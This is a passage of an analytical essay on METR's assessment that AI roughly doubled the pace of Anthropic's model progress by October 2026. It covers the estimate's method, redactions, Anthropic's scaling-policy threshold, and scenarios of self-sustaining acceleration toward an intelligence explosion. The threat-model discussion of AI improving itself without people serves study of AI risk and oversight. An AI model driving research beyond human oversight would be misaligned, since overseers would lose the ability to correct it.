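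Even a true doubling of research output might not double the pace of progress, because models also improve through larger training runs. Tadepalli attributes 46% of progress in time horizons to software. If the same share applied to Anthropic's progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, software progress would have to become about 3.2 times as fast to double the total. METR's researchers thought a large overall acceleration would be surprising, since it would probably require a big increase in some other input.

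### Two unpublished research questions

None of these measures shows whether AI can do a whole research project well. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

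Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. But the result fits the evidence from AIDE², where an agent improved steadily on scored tasks. An agent can write and run an experiment correctly but still choose the wrong experiment or fail to notice that the result doesn't answer the question.

The models have also improved since July. On Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. A model can therefore get much better at research tasks while its overall score hardly changes.

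### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to stop it.

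thezvi, a newsletter that quotes the assessment at length, lists the kinds of data that METR received. They include benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of the company's algorithmic efficiency, figures on training computation, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic also provided records of which employees had contributed to which advances, and METR interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not repeat the tests itself.

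METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the ECI, called the AECI. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most of the company's employees could start using them. It compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025.

The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier pace, the last year of progress would have taken about two years.

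Three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, are important to this result. Anthropic finished training the last of them in September or October. It published an earlier estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. The public models' scores alone could also fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a return to the old pace. Including the unreleased models' scores strengthens the evidence for a lasting change.

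METR also considered evidence other than benchmarks. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. These expectations make it less likely that METR found an acceleration because it was looking for one.

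### How much the 1.9 depends on the method

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the method of turning test results into an index. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

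This assumption matters because benchmark scores have no natural scale. Suppose one model solves 90% of a benchmark's tasks and the next solves 95%. The second model is slightly better if the last tasks are only slightly harder than the others, but much better if they are far harder. Recent models score near the top of more benchmarks than older models do, so the assumption can change the estimate of recent progress more than the estimate of earlier progress, which changes the ratio.

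METR notes that Anthropic's progress in the earlier period, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. If a more typical pace were 25% faster, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. The index also focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so the acceleration may be smaller for open-ended work.

METR also lists some reasons the estimate might be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

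Before METR published its assessment, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested two less dramatic explanations for the jump at Mythos Preview. The model may belong to a new, larger class, in which case progress could slow again once computing power returned to its trend. Anthropic may also optimize its models more heavily for its own benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

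METR's evidence counts against the first explanation. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and the models that followed Mythos also suggest that the change is lasting. The second explanation is harder to rule out because METR had to rely on scores that Anthropic produced.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic's progress was twice as fast as before, AI contributed 80 percentage points of the 100% increase, and without that contribution progress would still have been 1.2 times as fast. AI therefore multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). Its total effect could be larger, because it was already helping a little in the earlier period.

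This estimate rests partly on ruling out other explanations. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks that such factors probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI became more important later.

Anthropic's employees don't agree on how much AI contributed to the acceleration. One told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor. Steady hiring can also have a lasting effect, so the duration of the acceleration isn't enough to distinguish AI's effect from hiring's. METR had headcount records that could help, but outsiders can't see how it used them.

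The employees' estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and their own speed is different from the company's.

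If the polls were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals would have produced only about a twofold gain in the company's progress. That is possible, because faster employees still have to wait for training runs and compete for chips, but it is more likely that the poll results are also too high.

So far, AI has mostly contributed by assisting people. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

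This is strong evidence that AI helps to improve AI, which is the weakest of the claims, but it is not yet evidence that the improvement loop can run without people.

### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

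Outsiders therefore can't check several of the steps that led to METR's conclusions. The public version omits most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. It also relies mainly on benchmark scores, even though METR had seen detailed data on algorithmic efficiency. Those data would be especially useful because efficiency growth was the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's model.

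McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable concern if the evidence describes research methods. It is a weaker reason to withhold totals such as the growth in efficiency, though a competitor might still learn from those how much there is to gain. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and says that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine the evidence.

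Earlier reviews show that outsiders with access can find weaknesses in a company's evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate because the staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

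The next risk report came in August. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company said it was less confident about this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement.

METR compared this report with a private version. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that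 was occurring".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic had set a warning threshold at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

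McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of the speed of progress "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood on the threshold. On 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) linked to a TechCrunch article whose headline reported Anthropic's warning that it was very close to AI that builds itself. That warning is weaker evidence than the efficiency data would be, particularly when Anthropic is preparing to sell shares. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies have given it access to their models.

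### A one-time doubling or self-sustaining acceleration?

Anthropic's threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

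Her reading is plausible but depends on the comparison period. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained earlier rate as its baseline, while METR's figure of 1.9 uses the rate up to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow. But AI was already doing some of the work by 2025, so the rate without AI may have been even slower.

Crossing the threshold would not mean that an intelligence explosion had begun. Research could speed up once and then stay at the faster pace, as a company's work might after it buys better tools. The acceleration would sustain itself only if each improvement in AI sped up research again, without any growth in outside inputs.

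Anthropic recently made as much progress in about one year as it would have made in two at its old pace. The table shows how long the next four equal amounts of progress would take in three cases. In the second case, the pace rises by 50% for the first of these, then by 25% for the second, and so on.

| Stretch | Pace stays the same | Each rise is half the last | Pace doubles every time |
|---|---|---|---|
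| First | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| Second | 12 months | 6.4 months | 3 months |
| Third | 12 months | 5.7 months | 1.5 months |
| Fourth | 12 months | 5.4 months | 0.75 months |
| All four | 48 months | 25 months | 11 months |

In the second case, the time for each stretch never falls below about five months. In the third, infinitely many stretches would fit into a year, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. The past year's scores are compatible with all three cases, because we can't tell from one change of pace whether another will follow.

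People who expect an explosion soon tend to assume something like the third case. Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, instead extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures. He expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation by the end of that year is plausible. His forecast is about who does the work, so it could come true even if progress didn't keep speeding up.

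METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This makes the first case less certain than past experience with diminishing returns would suggest. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current view. Even if that view is right, progress could continue without accelerating further.

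Outside inputs also grew during the period METR studied, as training computation kept increasing and Anthropic hired more people. METR ruled out faster growth in computation as the cause of the acceleration, but nobody has measured what would have happened with a fixed number of chips and employees. METR's public figures also don't show how much research effort rose with each ECI point, so we can't tell from them whether the loop meets Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% more research effort per point.

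METR's figures make Naam's estimate of a much weaker loop harder to defend. His figures imply that AI had multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6. METR's suggest that by October AI had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7, and research effort must have risen by more than that if computing power followed its old trend and extra effort brought diminishing returns. But Naam was writing about somewhat earlier models, and the low end of METR's range, 1.3, is consistent with his estimate.
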